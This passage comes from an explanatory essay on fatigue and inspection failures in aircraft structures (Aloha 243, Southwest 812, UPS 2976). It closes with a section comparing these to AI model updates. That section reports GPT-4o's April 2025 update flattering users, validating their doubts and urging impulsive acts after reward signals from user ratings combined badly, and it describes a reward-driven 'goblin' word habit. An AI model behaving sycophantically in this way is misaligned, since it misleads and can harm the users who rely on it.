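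Treating each hole and its two 3 mm cracks as a single 10 mm crack gives a plastic zone of 0.26 mm. Two such zones come nowhere near spanning the 15.4 mm gap, so the small cracks do not join by themselves. A long crack in the same row has a much larger plastic zone:

| Crack on each side of every hole | Metal lost between holes | Long crack that would join the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 9% | 740 mm |
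| 3 mm | 28% | 580 mm |
| 6 mm | 56% | 350 mm |

When the long crack joins its neighbour, it becomes 25.4 mm longer and its plastic zone grows, but the next gap is no wider than the last. The crack can therefore run from hole to hole along the whole row without further load cycles, which is why the cracks join so suddenly.

These lengths are rough because the calculation ignores the straps, which would hold a crack back, and the curve of the cabin, which makes cracks bulge open. But it shows how a crack shorter than the distance between two frames could become unstoppable while the cracks ahead of it were only a few millimetres long. The NTSB thought that small cracks on N73711 had probably joined into a longer one like the crack the passenger saw. In another joint on the aircraft, the longest crack investigators found was 6.9 mm.

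Swift had already discussed the danger of multiple-site damage in the 1987 paper that analyzed the Comet's shell, published less than a year before the accident.

### Seventeen years of warnings

Airlines first reported corrosion in the 737's lap joints in 1970. Boeing responded that year with a service bulletin, which is advice that airlines may choose to follow. It recommended sealing the joints, but this was only partly effective. In 1972 a second bulletin recommended inspecting for corrosion, and Boeing stopped cold bonding on new aircraft. Boeing revised the bulletin in 1974 to warn that flying for long with failed bonds would lead to fatigue cracks, although nobody had yet found any in service.

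The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989), a letter to the FAA after the investigation, gives the rest of the sequence. Aloha itself made the first report of cracking in service, in 1984. A foreign airline reported several more cases in April 1987. Boeing then upgraded its bulletin to an alert and recommended inspecting all the lap joints. In October, Boeing found multiple-site cracking in its own test of a 737's rear fuselage.

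At about the same time, the FAA issued an airworthiness directive, which airlines must obey. It required them to inspect only the two joints along stringer 4, one of the lengthwise stiffeners near the top of the cabin. Airlines had already found cracks along stringers 10 and 14. An FAA employee later testified that the agency chose stringer 4 because statistics showed it was more likely to crack, and because inspecting every joint would take a lot of work. The joint that most probably failed on Flight 243 was along stringer 10 on the left.

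The statistics may well have been correct, but a joint that is less likely to crack still needs inspecting if its failure could destroy the aircraft, especially when the bad bonds are scattered at random.

Boeing's fatigue test had also been falsely reassuring. The company had pressurised a half-section of fuselage for the equivalent of two design lives and found no fatigue cracks. The NTSB thought this was probably because the bonds on the test article had been good. Like de Havilland's test section in 1953, it differed from the aircraft in service in the way that most affected fatigue cracking.

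### What Aloha's inspectors missed

Boeing recommended a major structural inspection, called a D check, every 20,000 flight hours. Aloha did one every 15,000 hours, but its flights were so short that its aircraft made about twice as many per hour as Boeing had assumed. They therefore made one and a half times as many flights between inspections as Boeing intended. At N73711's average number of flights per hour, 15,000 hours was about 38,000 flights.

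Maclin's figures suggest that Aloha's D checks were much too far apart. Boeing used crack growth on an in-service 737 with fully disbonded joints to estimate that cracks joined about six years after eddy currents could first detect one. That is 18,000 flights at the 3,000 a year Boeing assumed. A crack could start, become detectable and join others between two of Aloha's D checks.

Aloha also divided each D check into 52 packages spread over eight years and did much of the work overnight. It usually had no spare aircraft. The NTSB objected that nobody ever assessed the condition of a whole aircraft at one time, and that staff knew each aircraft had to fly in the morning.

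In November 1987 the airline inspected N73711's stringer 4 joints, as the directive required. Inspectors saw cracks on the right side and had them repaired in two places. Investigators later examined the metal between the repairs and found more cracks, some visible to the naked eye and many others long enough for eddy currents to detect. Maintenance staff said they had done an eddy current inspection, but there was no record of it.

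Two inspectors had independently checked this joint, and both missed the cracks. As with the F-111's factory inspections, a second check helped little when it had the same difficulties as the first. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1989) to the airlines' trade association describes the task. An inspector had to look closely at about 1,300 rivets, and might then have to use a probe to test 360 more in a panel. He worked from scaffolding or on top of the fuselage, sometimes tied to the hangar roof by a rope, and usually at night. After seeing hundreds of sound rivets, he could easily stop expecting a crack. The inspector who found the cracks needing repair had received two hours of formal training in these methods.

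Aloha's repair was also incomplete. Boeing's bulletin called for replacing every remaining flush rivet in the top row of a cracked panel with a larger, protruding one. Aloha and some other airlines read the directive as requiring this only where they patched the skin. The NTSB agreed that the wording was open to misinterpretation.

After the accident, investigators found visible damage on almost every 737 Aloha had, including bulging skin, flaking paint and rivets whose heads had popped off. Two other aircraft were beyond economic repair. The NTSB concluded that staff had come to accept such signs of damage as normal.

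Boeing had seen this in November 1987, when it assessed Aloha's maintenance at the airline's request. It reported that the most heavily used 737s had deteriorated and that the airline urgently needed a structures engineer. The FAA's inspector for the airline, who was also responsible for nine other operators and seven repair stations, was refused access to Boeing's findings. An FAA team visited Aloha in December but mostly examined manuals and records, and none of its findings concerned the structure of the aircraft.

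### Who was responsible

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the failed bonds and fatigue damage. The contributing factors it listed included poor supervision by the airline's management, poor oversight by the FAA, the narrow directive, and the lack of a permanent repair from Boeing once the bonding problems were known.

One board member dissented. He accepted that fatigue cracking had caused the accident but did not think Aloha's maintenance should be singled out when Boeing and the FAA had also failed.

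Considerable evidence supports the dissent. Boeing had created the weak joint and known about it for years, and the FAA had decided not to require inspections of the place where it failed. After the accident, the FAA received reports of cracks from across the 737 fleet, so other airlines had missed them too.

However, Aloha had more warning than most airlines. It had already found a 7.5-inch (190 mm) crack along stringer 10 on another of its aircraft, and Boeing had advised it to inspect every joint. It also missed detectable cracks along stringer 4, where inspection was compulsory. A wider directive might therefore not have saved N73711, and the NTSB said only that it might have made the accident less likely.

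### The "fluid hammer" theory

Matt Austin, a mechanical engineer who specialised in boilers, proposed a different account of how the cabin broke up, which Gary Stoller described in USA Today in 2001. Austin thought the skin first opened as designed, in a hole about 10 inches square. He thought the flight attendant's body then briefly blocked the hole, and the sudden stop in airflow caused a pressure spike that tore off the rest. He based this on marks on the outside of the fuselage, about 5 feet behind where the NTSB thought the break-up began.

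Brian Richardson, who had led the NTSB group that studied the break-up, said that Austin "may well have nailed the cause". But he still stood by the NTSB's conclusion, because he doubted that the hole had stayed small long enough to be blocked. The NTSB declined to reopen the case. Boeing said it had simulated a blocked hole in 1965 and found only that the cabin held pressure longer.

Nobody can settle the order of events without the missing skin. Austin agreed that fatigue cracks had weakened the structure, so inspectors would still need to find such cracks even if his theory is right. The theory would also give a reason to doubt that a flap is a safe way for a crowded cabin to lose pressure.

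### Repairs, corrosion and old age

The accident changed how manufacturers and airlines maintain old aircraft. They had relied, as the US Air Force once did, on repeated inspection and repair. N73711 already had more than two dozen fuselage repairs, mostly patches, which can hide the metal beneath them. The FAA came to prefer permanent repairs or replacement for known fatigue problems, because people are unreliable at checking repeatedly for the same crack. It also introduced a rule on assessing repairs to pressurised cabins.

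Airlines also had to set up corrosion programmes. Wanhill and colleagues describe three levels of damage. Level 1 is light or local corrosion that a mechanic can polish out, level 2 needs a local repair or partial replacement, and level 3 is an immediate danger. A programme counts as effective only if inspectors find nothing worse than level 1. Airlines schedule corrosion inspections by calendar time, because metal corrodes even in a parked aircraft, and fatigue inspections by number of flights. Many airlines have adjusted the fatigue schedule to fit the corrosion schedule, so they only have to open up the structure once for both inspections.

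In 1989 the NTSB recommended testing every new type of jet airliner for at least two design lives. The FAA's 1998 rule on full-scale tests closed the gap in testing that the Lusaka crash had exposed, but a full-scale test might not have caught the problem on Flight 243. The 737 had already passed a two-lifetime test, and a few years of testing in a hangar cannot reproduce the effects of two decades of sea air.

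Inspections can be slow to reach the aircraft that need them. In December 1998 a Delta Air Lines technician working on a Boeing 727 happened to notice two cracks in the lower skin. They were the ends of a single 20-inch crack, mostly hidden under the outer sheet, which had formed when small cracks at each fastener joined. Boeing had recommended an inspection for this in 1993, and the FAA had made it compulsory in June 1998, but the deadline allowed this aircraft another year and 3,000 flights from that date. The aircraft had made 55,439 flights, fewer than its design goal of 60,000.

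### The return of a fixed life

A further FAA rule took effect in 2011 for airliners heavier than 75,000 pounds (34 tonnes). It requires manufacturers to set a limit of validity for each type, in flights, hours or both. The evidence behind the maintenance programme no longer supports flying the aircraft beyond this limit. An airline may not fly past it unless the FAA approves a higher limit based on new evidence.

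Wanhill and colleagues call this in effect a safe-life equivalent, which is striking because airliner manufacturers had mostly abandoned safe life after the Comet. The reason is that multiple-site damage, in which small cracks form in neighbouring holes, reduces the critical crack length and leaves inspectors less time to find a crack.

The plate from the first section illustrates the effect. Mayville and Sigelmann cite 0.1 inches (2.5 mm) as the shortest crack that regular inspections can reliably find. Suppose a crack of this length grows from each side of a single 4 mm hole. If the surrounding metal is sound, the growth law gives about 35,000 cycles before the plate breaks. If every hole in the row is cracked and the row fails when the cracks reach 6.6 mm, only about 15,000 cycles remain. The true number would be lower, because neighbouring cracks speed up each other's growth. Inspectors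 who could find only cracks of 8 mm or more would miss these however often they looked, because the row would fail before the cracks grew that long.

When there are cracks at hundreds of holes, inspectors will miss some, and the ones they miss weaken the metal around the ones they find.

At some age, then, inspecting more often no longer works. Unlike with the Comet's safe life, inspections continue up to the new limit and still protect against an isolated crack. The limit also applies to the whole aircraft, and it can rise if the manufacturer does more tests or replaces the parts that are wearing out.

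A limit would probably have prevented the accident to Flight 243. Even if Boeing had trusted its test and set the limit at the full design life of 75,000 flights, N73711 would have been retired about 15,000 flights earlier. A similar limit would not have helped with the Delta 727, which was still within its design goal.

### Southwest Airlines Flight 812

On 1 April 2011, less than three months after the rule took effect, a lap joint failed on another 737, Southwest Airlines Flight 812, as it climbed through 34,000 feet after leaving Phoenix with 122 people aboard. The NTSB's *Rapid Decompression Due to Fuselage Rupture* puts the opening at about 60 inches by 8 (1.5 metres by 20 cm). The crew descended and landed at Yuma, Arizona. Two people were slightly injured.

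The aircraft was a 737-300, a later version without the cold-bonded joints. It was 15 years old and had made just under 40,000 flights, fewer than half as many as N73711. AINonline's *NTSB Sheds More Light on Southwest Scare* (2011) reported that investigators found fatigue cracks at at least 42 of the 58 rivet holes along the break.

The NTSB traced the cracks to the factory. Workers had installed a roof panel incorrectly, so its holes did not line up with those in the panel below, and had misdrilled most of the holes in the lower row of rivets. The agency described "extremely poor manufacturing technique" (Claims Journal, 2013).

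The upper of the two overlapping sheets hid the cracks in the lower one from outside. In 1989 the NTSB had warned that the older 737s might eventually crack there, once airlines had replaced the top row of rivets and the joints began to last longer. The cause in 2011 was different, but inspectors faced the same difficulty. Nobody had checked these joints extensively before the accident, according to Scientific American's *What Causes an Airline Fuselage to Rupture Mid-Flight?*.

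This time the skin did open in a flap, even though most of the holes along the break were cracked. That fits Boeing's test on the retired 737 and makes the loose straps on Flight 243 look more important, although two accidents to different versions of an aircraft cannot prove it.

AVweb's *Poor Workmanship Behind Southwest Decompression* describes the faulty assembly as apparently isolated, but Southwest found cracks in the lap joints of five other aircraft within days. According to Hashmi, Boeing had not expected cracks in these joints before about 60,000 flights. Boeing then asked airlines to inspect 737s built between 1993 and 2000, starting with 175 that had made more than 30,000 flights. A limit of validity based on normal ageing could not have protected Flight 812, because badly drilled holes made the joint fail long before the aircraft was old.

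## UPS Flight 2976 in 2025 and the inspections that did not find the cracks

On Southwest Flight 812, bad drilling caused a joint to crack before Boeing expected any trouble there. On UPS Flight 2976, the evidence so far suggests that a bearing broke first and overloaded the surrounding fittings that held an engine to the wing. The fittings failed about 8,000 flights before their first detailed inspection was due.

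The aircraft, a three-engined MD-11 freighter bound for Honolulu, was taking off from Louisville, Kentucky, on 4 November 2025. Just after the pilots raised the nose, the left engine and the pylon joining it to the wing tore away. The burning engine passed over the fuselage. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the aircraft climbed no higher than about 30 feet (9 metres). Its landing gear hit the roof of a UPS warehouse, and it crashed into a storage yard and two more buildings. The accident killed the three crew and twelve people on the ground, one of whom died 51 days later, according to NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy's *Opening Remarks at the NTSB Investigative Hearing on UPS Flight 2976* (2026).

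By early December 2026 the NTSB had not published its final report or named a probable cause. In May the NTSB (2026) had said only that it hoped to finish by May 2027. In July, ABC News' *UPS never required inspection of part that failed before engine flew off* (2026) gave late 2026 or early 2027 as the likely publication date. The agency's laboratory has already reported firm findings about which parts cracked. Much of the other information comes from testimony at a hearing in May 2026 and from submissions released on 1 July by companies that are also defending lawsuits over the crash.

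### A split ring and two cracked lugs

Each pylon has two metal fittings at the back, bolted together. Each fitting ends in a lug, a thick eye like the one at the root of the 707's tailplane spar. The two eyes line up and hold a single steel bearing, a ball inside a close-fitting outer ring called the race. A bolt through the ball attaches the pylon to a fork-shaped bracket under the wing. A groove about a quarter of an inch (6 mm) wide runs around the inside of the race to carry grease.

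The ring on the crashed aircraft had split into front and back halves. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* (January 2026) traces the split to fatigue cracks that started all the way around the edge of the groove, where stress concentrates. The cracks had grown through about 75% of the broken surface before the rest broke.

The rear lug had fatigue cracks on both sides of its eye, starting at the edge nearest the front lug. The front lug had a fatigue crack on one side, and its other side had broken purely from overload.

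An intact ring fills both eyes and spreads the load between them. Once the ring splits, the ball's round shape tends to push the halves apart, and they can slide out of the front and back of the lugs. The halves then press unevenly on the lugs, which can bend or crack. Aviation Week's account of the hearing, *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026), explains that the pull on the cracked lug was greatest as the aircraft raised its nose. Both lugs broke at that moment, and the engine swung forward and up.

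The NTSB has not reported when the ring split or how many flights the lugs lasted afterwards, and it is still studying why the aircraft could not climb. UPS argues in its submission that the crash was inevitable once the pylon came off. Boeing officials testified that the MD-11's designers had not considered a complete separation of the pylon, according to Godlewski in *UPS Crash Hearing Scrutinizes MD-11 Design Component*.

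### Ten earlier failures

Investigators found records of ten earlier cases in which this ring had broken on an MD-11. Operators had reported seven to Boeing and four to the FAA. Only two cases reached both, and one reached neither.

In the first case, in 2002, the ring had broken in half and the front lug had bent, leaving a 0.8 mm gap between the tops of the two lugs. Boeing told the operator to replace the bearing immediately and the whole fitting at the next major overhaul. Boeing reports the cases in its formal safety review to the FAA, but investigators found no sign that it put this one through that review.

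In September 2007 a maintenance company found a broken ring and a cracked lug on an aircraft with only 6,058 flights. The crack was too deep to grind out, so Boeing again recommended replacing the whole fitting. This time Boeing held a safety review, which concluded that the broken bearing was "not a safety issue". Boeing told the FAA that a crack in the lug would hardly grow, that one lug would hold if the other failed, and that mechanics would look at the area every 30 months.

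Boeing's claim about crack growth may have been correct for a lug with an intact bearing. But a split ring changes the load on the lug, and it is not clear which loads Boeing used.

The claim about the second lug had a more basic weakness, because the two lugs share a bearing, and when its ring splits it can damage both. Two lugs do protect well against a crack that starts in one of them by chance. The 707's designers had overlooked a different connection between a part and its back-up, and at Lusaka a break in an unexpected place overloaded the back-up.

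Boeing redesigned the bearing without the groove and told airlines about it in a May 2008 service letter, a type of notice normally used for routine information. Boeing uses service bulletins for more serious problems. The letter covered only the September 2007 case and left out the cracked lug.

Three more reports arrived within nine months. One concerned a UPS aircraft, and in another the lugs had bent apart by 0.7 mm. Boeing revised its letter in February 2011 to cover four broken rings on three aircraft, but again did not mention damage to the lugs. It told airlines that a broken ring "would not result in a safety of flight condition". It recommended switching to the new bearing only when a bearing was no longer fit for use, and still allowed airlines to fit the old design.

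The manufacturer had once taken a more serious view. In a 1980 bulletin, McDonnell Douglas, which designed the MD-11 and merged with Boeing in 1997, called failures of this kind of ring a "safety of flight condition", according to Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The bulletin followed the 1979 crash of a DC-10, the MD-11's predecessor, in Chicago. That aircraft had also lost its left engine and pylon on take-off, and 273 people died. Boeing officials testified that the two models have "very similar" pylons, according to WDRB, a Louisville television station.

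### A threshold for the wrong failure

The crashed MD-11 was built in 1991 and had flown 92,992 hours in 21,043 flights. Its flights averaged almost four and a half hours, far longer than the Aloha 737's. The number of flights was the measure of age that mattered for the lugs. At about 29,200 flights, inspectors were due to examine them with more advanced methods than the naked eye. The aircraft had reached 72% of that number, so inspectors had not yet done this examination, and the rules did not yet require it.

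The threshold was originally 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise it to 29,260, in a request covering 104 structural parts of the MD-11. The change would let airlines combine more of their major maintenance and keep aircraft out of service for less time, according to Insurance Journal's *UPS Never Required Detailed Inspection of Part That Failed in Louisville Crash* (2026). Boeing supported the request with a fatigue life calculation from the aircraft's original certification, and the FAA approved it.

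By then Boeing had years of evidence that the rings could break much earlier. AVweb's *Guest Post*, by the safety engineer Teresa Konopka, lists the ages of five of the aircraft involved:

| Broken ring found | Flights | Share of original threshold | Share of raised threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2002 | 8,515 | 43% | 29% |
| August 2007 | 8,663 | 44% | 30% |
| September 2007 | 6,058 | 30% | 21% |
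| October 2008 | 11,172 | 56% | 38% |
| February 2009 | 13,650 | 69% | 47% |
| Flight 2976, November 2025 | 21,043 | 106% | 72% |

Homendy told Boeing and the FAA at the hearing, "you didn't even get to 19,900 cycles". These are the ages at which someone found the damage, so the rings must have broken at least slightly earlier.

The original threshold of 19,900 flights would have required an inspection of Flight 2976's lugs 1,143 flights before the crash, or nearly two years at the aircraft's average of about 620 flights a year. The inspection might well have saved the aircraft, but only if the ring had already split or the lugs had already cracked by then, which is unknown. The same threshold was too late for the aircraft in the other five rows, including the one with a cracked lug.

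Both thresholds were based on how long a lug should last under the load its designers expected, but a lug around a broken ring carries a different load.

The plate from the first section shows how large the error can be. It should last 95,000 cycles, so suppose engineers schedule the first inspection at half of that, or 47,500. After 30,000 cycles a neighbouring part breaks and raises the stress in the plate by half. The crack now grows more than three times as fast at any given length, and the plate breaks at about 46,700 cycles, just before the first inspection. If the neighbour breaks at the very start, the plate lasts only about 25,600 cycles. (The increase of a half is only for illustration, because the NTSB has not published how much a split ring raises the stress in an MD-11's lugs.)

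A larger safety margin on the plate's life is a poor remedy, because the new failure time depends mostly on when the neighbouring part breaks. Engineers would do better to ask how long that part lasts, how they would know it had broken, and how long the plate lasts afterwards. For the MD-11, this would have meant an inspection threshold based on the bearing's age and an inspection interval based on how fast a lug cracks once the ring has split. Boeing had no reason to work these out while it believed that a broken ring could not cause the pylon to fail.

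How Boeing and the FAA classified the parts helped this belief last. A "principal structural element" is a part that carries significant load and could destroy the aircraft if it failed. During the MD-11's development, the pylon's manufacturer put the lugs in this category but not the bearing. An FAA witness testified that the bearing belongs there too, because its failure can shorten the lugs' fatigue life, according to AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design*.

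The FAA let Boeing delay inspection of the lugs by 47% even though they were already in the strictest category. Konopka's suggestion that the FAA approved the later threshold too readily because it regarded the lugs and bearing as secondary structure therefore cannot be the whole explanation. An FAA witness said the agency relies on the applicant for the data behind requests to delay inspections. Putting the bearing in a stricter category would have helped only if someone had also compared the calculation with the reports of broken rings.

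### The inspection UPS did not require

Boeing recommended that mechanics look for a broken ring by checking whether it stuck out at the front or back, since the ring normally sits flush with the lugs. Boeing added this check to the MD-11's maintenance manual and told airlines that it would be part of the regular visual inspections of the pylon.

The NTSB's lead investigator testified in May that UPS had reviewed Boeing's letters and decided it did not need to do anything, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says UPS Didn't Act After 2011 Boeing Letter on Defect* (2026). In its July submission, UPS gave two reasons: Boeing had told airlines that the problem did not endanger flight and that existing inspections were sufficient, and Boeing had never added the new check to the approved maintenance schedule. The schedule determines which jobs an airline has to do, while the manual explains how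 to do them.

Chris Hentz, vice president of ST Engineering San Antonio Aerospace, which inspected the pylon for UPS, wrote in the company's own submission that UPS had asked his mechanics to look for corrosion, not for signs of a failed bearing. Both companies pointed out that Boeing had contradicted itself by calling the existing inspection requirements sufficient in the same letter in which it wrote that changes to the inspection of the bearing "were warranted".

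UPS can argue strongly that the problem seemed less serious than it was, because Boeing knew about the bent and cracked lugs and left them out of both letters. Its defence for not adding the check is weaker. One of its own aircraft had already had a broken ring, Boeing had described what to look for, and mechanics were inspecting the area anyway, so adding a line to the work card would have taken little effort.

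The check might not have saved Flight 2976. Like the visual checks on the 707, it cannot detect a growing crack, only a ring that has split completely and whose halves have moved. Mechanics had last inspected the left pylon mount on 28 October 2021, four years and roughly 2,500 flights before the crash. If the ring split after that date, the check would have found nothing that day, even if done perfectly.

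The inspections were further apart than Boeing had assumed. Its figure of 30 months came from two kinds of visual inspection, each done every 60 months and staggered so that they alternated at equal intervals. UPS did each kind every 72 months, and had last done both on the same day. Neither was due again until October 2027. On Boeing's staggered schedule, someone would have looked at the mount again by about April 2024.

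The bearing is also hard to inspect because the wing bracket hides most of it while the pylon is on the aircraft. Insurance Journal reports that problems are hard to see without removing the engine. After the accident, inspectors found displaced rings on three of UPS's 26 MD-11s and on one DC-10, according to AVweb's *NTSB: Tuesday Focuses On MD-11 Pylon Bearing Reports*. About one in nine of UPS's MD-11s had therefore been flying with a displaced ring that routine inspections either missed or were too infrequent to catch.

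Mechanics worked close to the part on 18 October 2025, 17 days before the crash, when they greased the pylon's bearings at the end of more than a month of maintenance in San Antonio. But greasing was a separate task from inspection, and the inspection was not due.

Removing the pylon for a better view can introduce a new fault, which is a reason not to do it more often than necessary. In 1979, American Airlines took the engine off the Chicago DC-10 to inspect this bearing, according to Guzzetti. Mechanics then damaged the mount by using a forklift to put the engine back, and the NTSB blamed this damage for the accident.

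### What Boeing, the FAA and UPS accept

Officials from Boeing and the FAA acknowledged at the hearing that they had not realised a broken bearing could lead to the lugs breaking. Scott Hirsch, who directs fleet operations at Boeing, testified that today's rules would require the company to report to the FAA the incidents behind its updated service letter. He could not explain how Boeing had decided at the time which incidents to report. Boeing no longer has its analysis of the 2002 case, so it cannot show why it set that case aside.

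Boeing did not concede that the basic design was wrong. Its witnesses described the mount as fail-safe because the second lug should hold if the first breaks. UPS replied that the crash had disproved this. Todd Martin of the FAA declined to take a side because the bearing had caused both lugs to fail together.

Martin's answer is defensible if "fail-safe" means only that either lug can carry the load after the other breaks, as long as everything else is sound. But for the people who depend on the mount, it matters whether one failure can lead to the loss of an engine, and here one did. By the end of the hearing, Boeing had not reclassified the bearing as a principal structural element.

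The FAA placed some of the blame on what Boeing had told it. Melanie Violette, one of its technical advisers, testified that nobody had told the agency that the lug found in September 2007 was cracked. She said the decision might have been different if they had. Boeing did cite a crack growth analysis to the FAA, but it is unclear whether Boeing presented the crack as real or hypothetical.

FAA officials also argued that four reports spread over many years would not have revealed a trend, according to NTD's *NTSB Hearing on UPS Cargo Crash Reveals Systemic Gaps in Aircraft Safety*. Boeing alone sends the FAA about 4,000 reports a year, of which about half describe a potential safety problem and 50 to 100 lead to mandatory action. Airlines also file reports, but they use inconsistent names for the same part, which makes it hard to search for similar cases.

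Still, the FAA did not need a trend to see that something was wrong. A count of failures can show how often rings break, but inspectors have to look at the lugs to judge how much a break matters. The safety case claimed that a broken bearing would not cause the lugs to fail, so a single cracked lug beside a broken bearing was a good reason to recheck that claim. Boeing had a report of one in 2007.

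UPS has conceded little. David Springer, its senior director of engineering, said Boeing's letters had made the problem "sound almost benign", and that UPS would have asked very different questions had it known about the lugs. That seems plausible, though it can't be tested now. Guzzetti thinks all four organisations (Boeing, UPS, the FAA and the maintenance company) had some role in the accident. On the evidence so far, Boeing's role looks the largest, because it was the only one that both knew about the damaged lugs and had judged them harmless.

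### Grounding and return to service

UPS grounded its MD-11s on 7 November 2025 on Boeing's advice. The next day, the FAA ordered all operators to do the same, and a week later it extended the order to the DC-10, which has a similar design. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (FAA, 2025) required operators to inspect each aircraft and correct any faults by an FAA-approved method before flying it again. UPS retired all its MD-11s in January 2026.

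In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing's plan for the other MD-11s. Transport Topics' *FAA Ends MD-11 Grounding After Boeing Review* reports that Boeing then sent operators inspection instructions. Mechanics must replace the bearings before an aircraft can fly. FedEx does this by removing the pylons and shipping them to its maintenance bases. Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that FedEx resumed commercial MD-11 flights on 10 May.

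The inspections are now more frequent, and operators must replace the bearings every 4,000 flights, whatever their condition, so the bearing has a safe life. The limit is about two-thirds of 6,058 flights, the lowest known age at which anyone had found a broken ring. Dividing the average age of the five early cases, about 9,600 flights, by the usual scatter factor of three would give a stricter limit of 3,200. But those bearings were of the old design, and the new limit is not the only safeguard, because inspectors will also check the lugs.

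FedEx plans to keep its 29 MD-11s until 2032. If they fly about as often as the UPS aircraft did, a new bearing will reach its limit in around six and a half years, so most of the planes may never need a second replacement.

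## GPT-4o in April 2025 and change through successive updates

Unlike the metal in an aircraft, an AI model does not wear out with use. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, and these stay the same however many people use it. A released system can still change in three ways. The developer can update the weights. The system's behaviour can also shift during a long conversation, because the model processes the earlier messages again before each reply. Finally, the system can store memories from past work and read them later, which the next section covers.

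OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had released five major updates to it by May 2025. The April 2025 update made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each conversation, to limit the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

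### How changes that looked good combined badly

In that first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second account, published on 2 May, gives more detail. Part of a chatbot's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to memory.

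Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6. Engineers then add two new signals, each of which scores the frank answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.8. If each new signal counts for 15% of the total and the main signal for the remaining 70%, the frank answer's total is 0.61 and the flattering one's is 0.66.

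| New signals in use | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Either one alone | 0.655 | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Engineers who tried each signal alone would see the frank answer score higher both times. With both signals, the flattering answer scores higher, so training pushes the model towards flattery. The numbers are illustrative because OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weightings.

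### What the tests measured

OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release checked mostly for harm that a malicious user might cause. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it.

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to get thumbs-up ratings. Flattery would therefore raise the model's score in the test for the same reason it had in training. The F-111's factory inspections had a similar weakness, because the flaw's angle hid it from more than one method.

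Expert testers, who spend time talking to each new version, came closest to finding the problem when some of them reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a republished New York Times investigation, cites four company employees who said that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it.

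If OpenAI is right, it needed a better test. But if the employees are right, people had already noticed the problem, and a better test would have helped only if managers had given it more weight than the user trial.

OpenAI promised changes that address both possibilities. It would add sycophancy to its release tests. It would also block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the only evidence was testers' judgment and the user trial looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future.

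### Closer to an overload than to fatigue

The crash of a Boeing 707 at Lusaka is a good parallel. Boeing had stiffened the aircraft's tailplane but rechecked it only for static strength. OpenAI also made changes for sensible reasons and did not test the property that changed. This does not make the GPT-4o case one of fatigue, because tests can miss something important in any kind of failure.

Fatigue requires repeated loading, but GPT-4o went wrong within days of a single release. In the calculation above, the two signals cause harm as soon as they are combined, much as two loads together might break a wing that could have carried either one alone.

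OpenAI could also undo the change. A developer can keep an exact copy of the old weights and put it back, whereas nobody can return a cracked spar to its state of a month earlier. (Restoring the model did nothing, of course, for anyone who had already acted on its advice.)

The Decoder reports that the restored version of GPT-4o also had sycophancy issues, and OpenAI said its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Sycophancy might therefore have been building up over earlier updates. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a measurement for each version, so a steady rise is hard to tell apart from a constant level with one jump at the end.

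### A habit that grew from release to release

A harmless quirk in later models is a better match for slow crack growth. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. A safety researcher noticed the words, and staff measured the increase at the time but did not find it especially alarming.

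The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. A reward signal meant to encourage the personality had given higher scores to answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked.

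The habit also spread to answers given without the Nerdy personality. Developers sometimes train on a model's own answers, so a habit that training has rewarded can appear in the next round of examples and become stronger. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5.

This feedback resembles crack growth, in which a longer crack grows faster. Removing the original cause did not stop the feedback immediately. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

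The comparison is weaker for prediction. Engineers can measure how fast an alloy cracks and apply the result to the next part made from it. OpenAI trained each of these models differently, and a handful of releases is too few to establish a growth rate. Goblins were also easy to count once someone knew the word to look for, while sycophancy can take many forms.

### Three faults that looked like one decline

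What users experience as gradual decline may be several sudden changes. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

- On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning before an answer, and it reversed this on 7 April.
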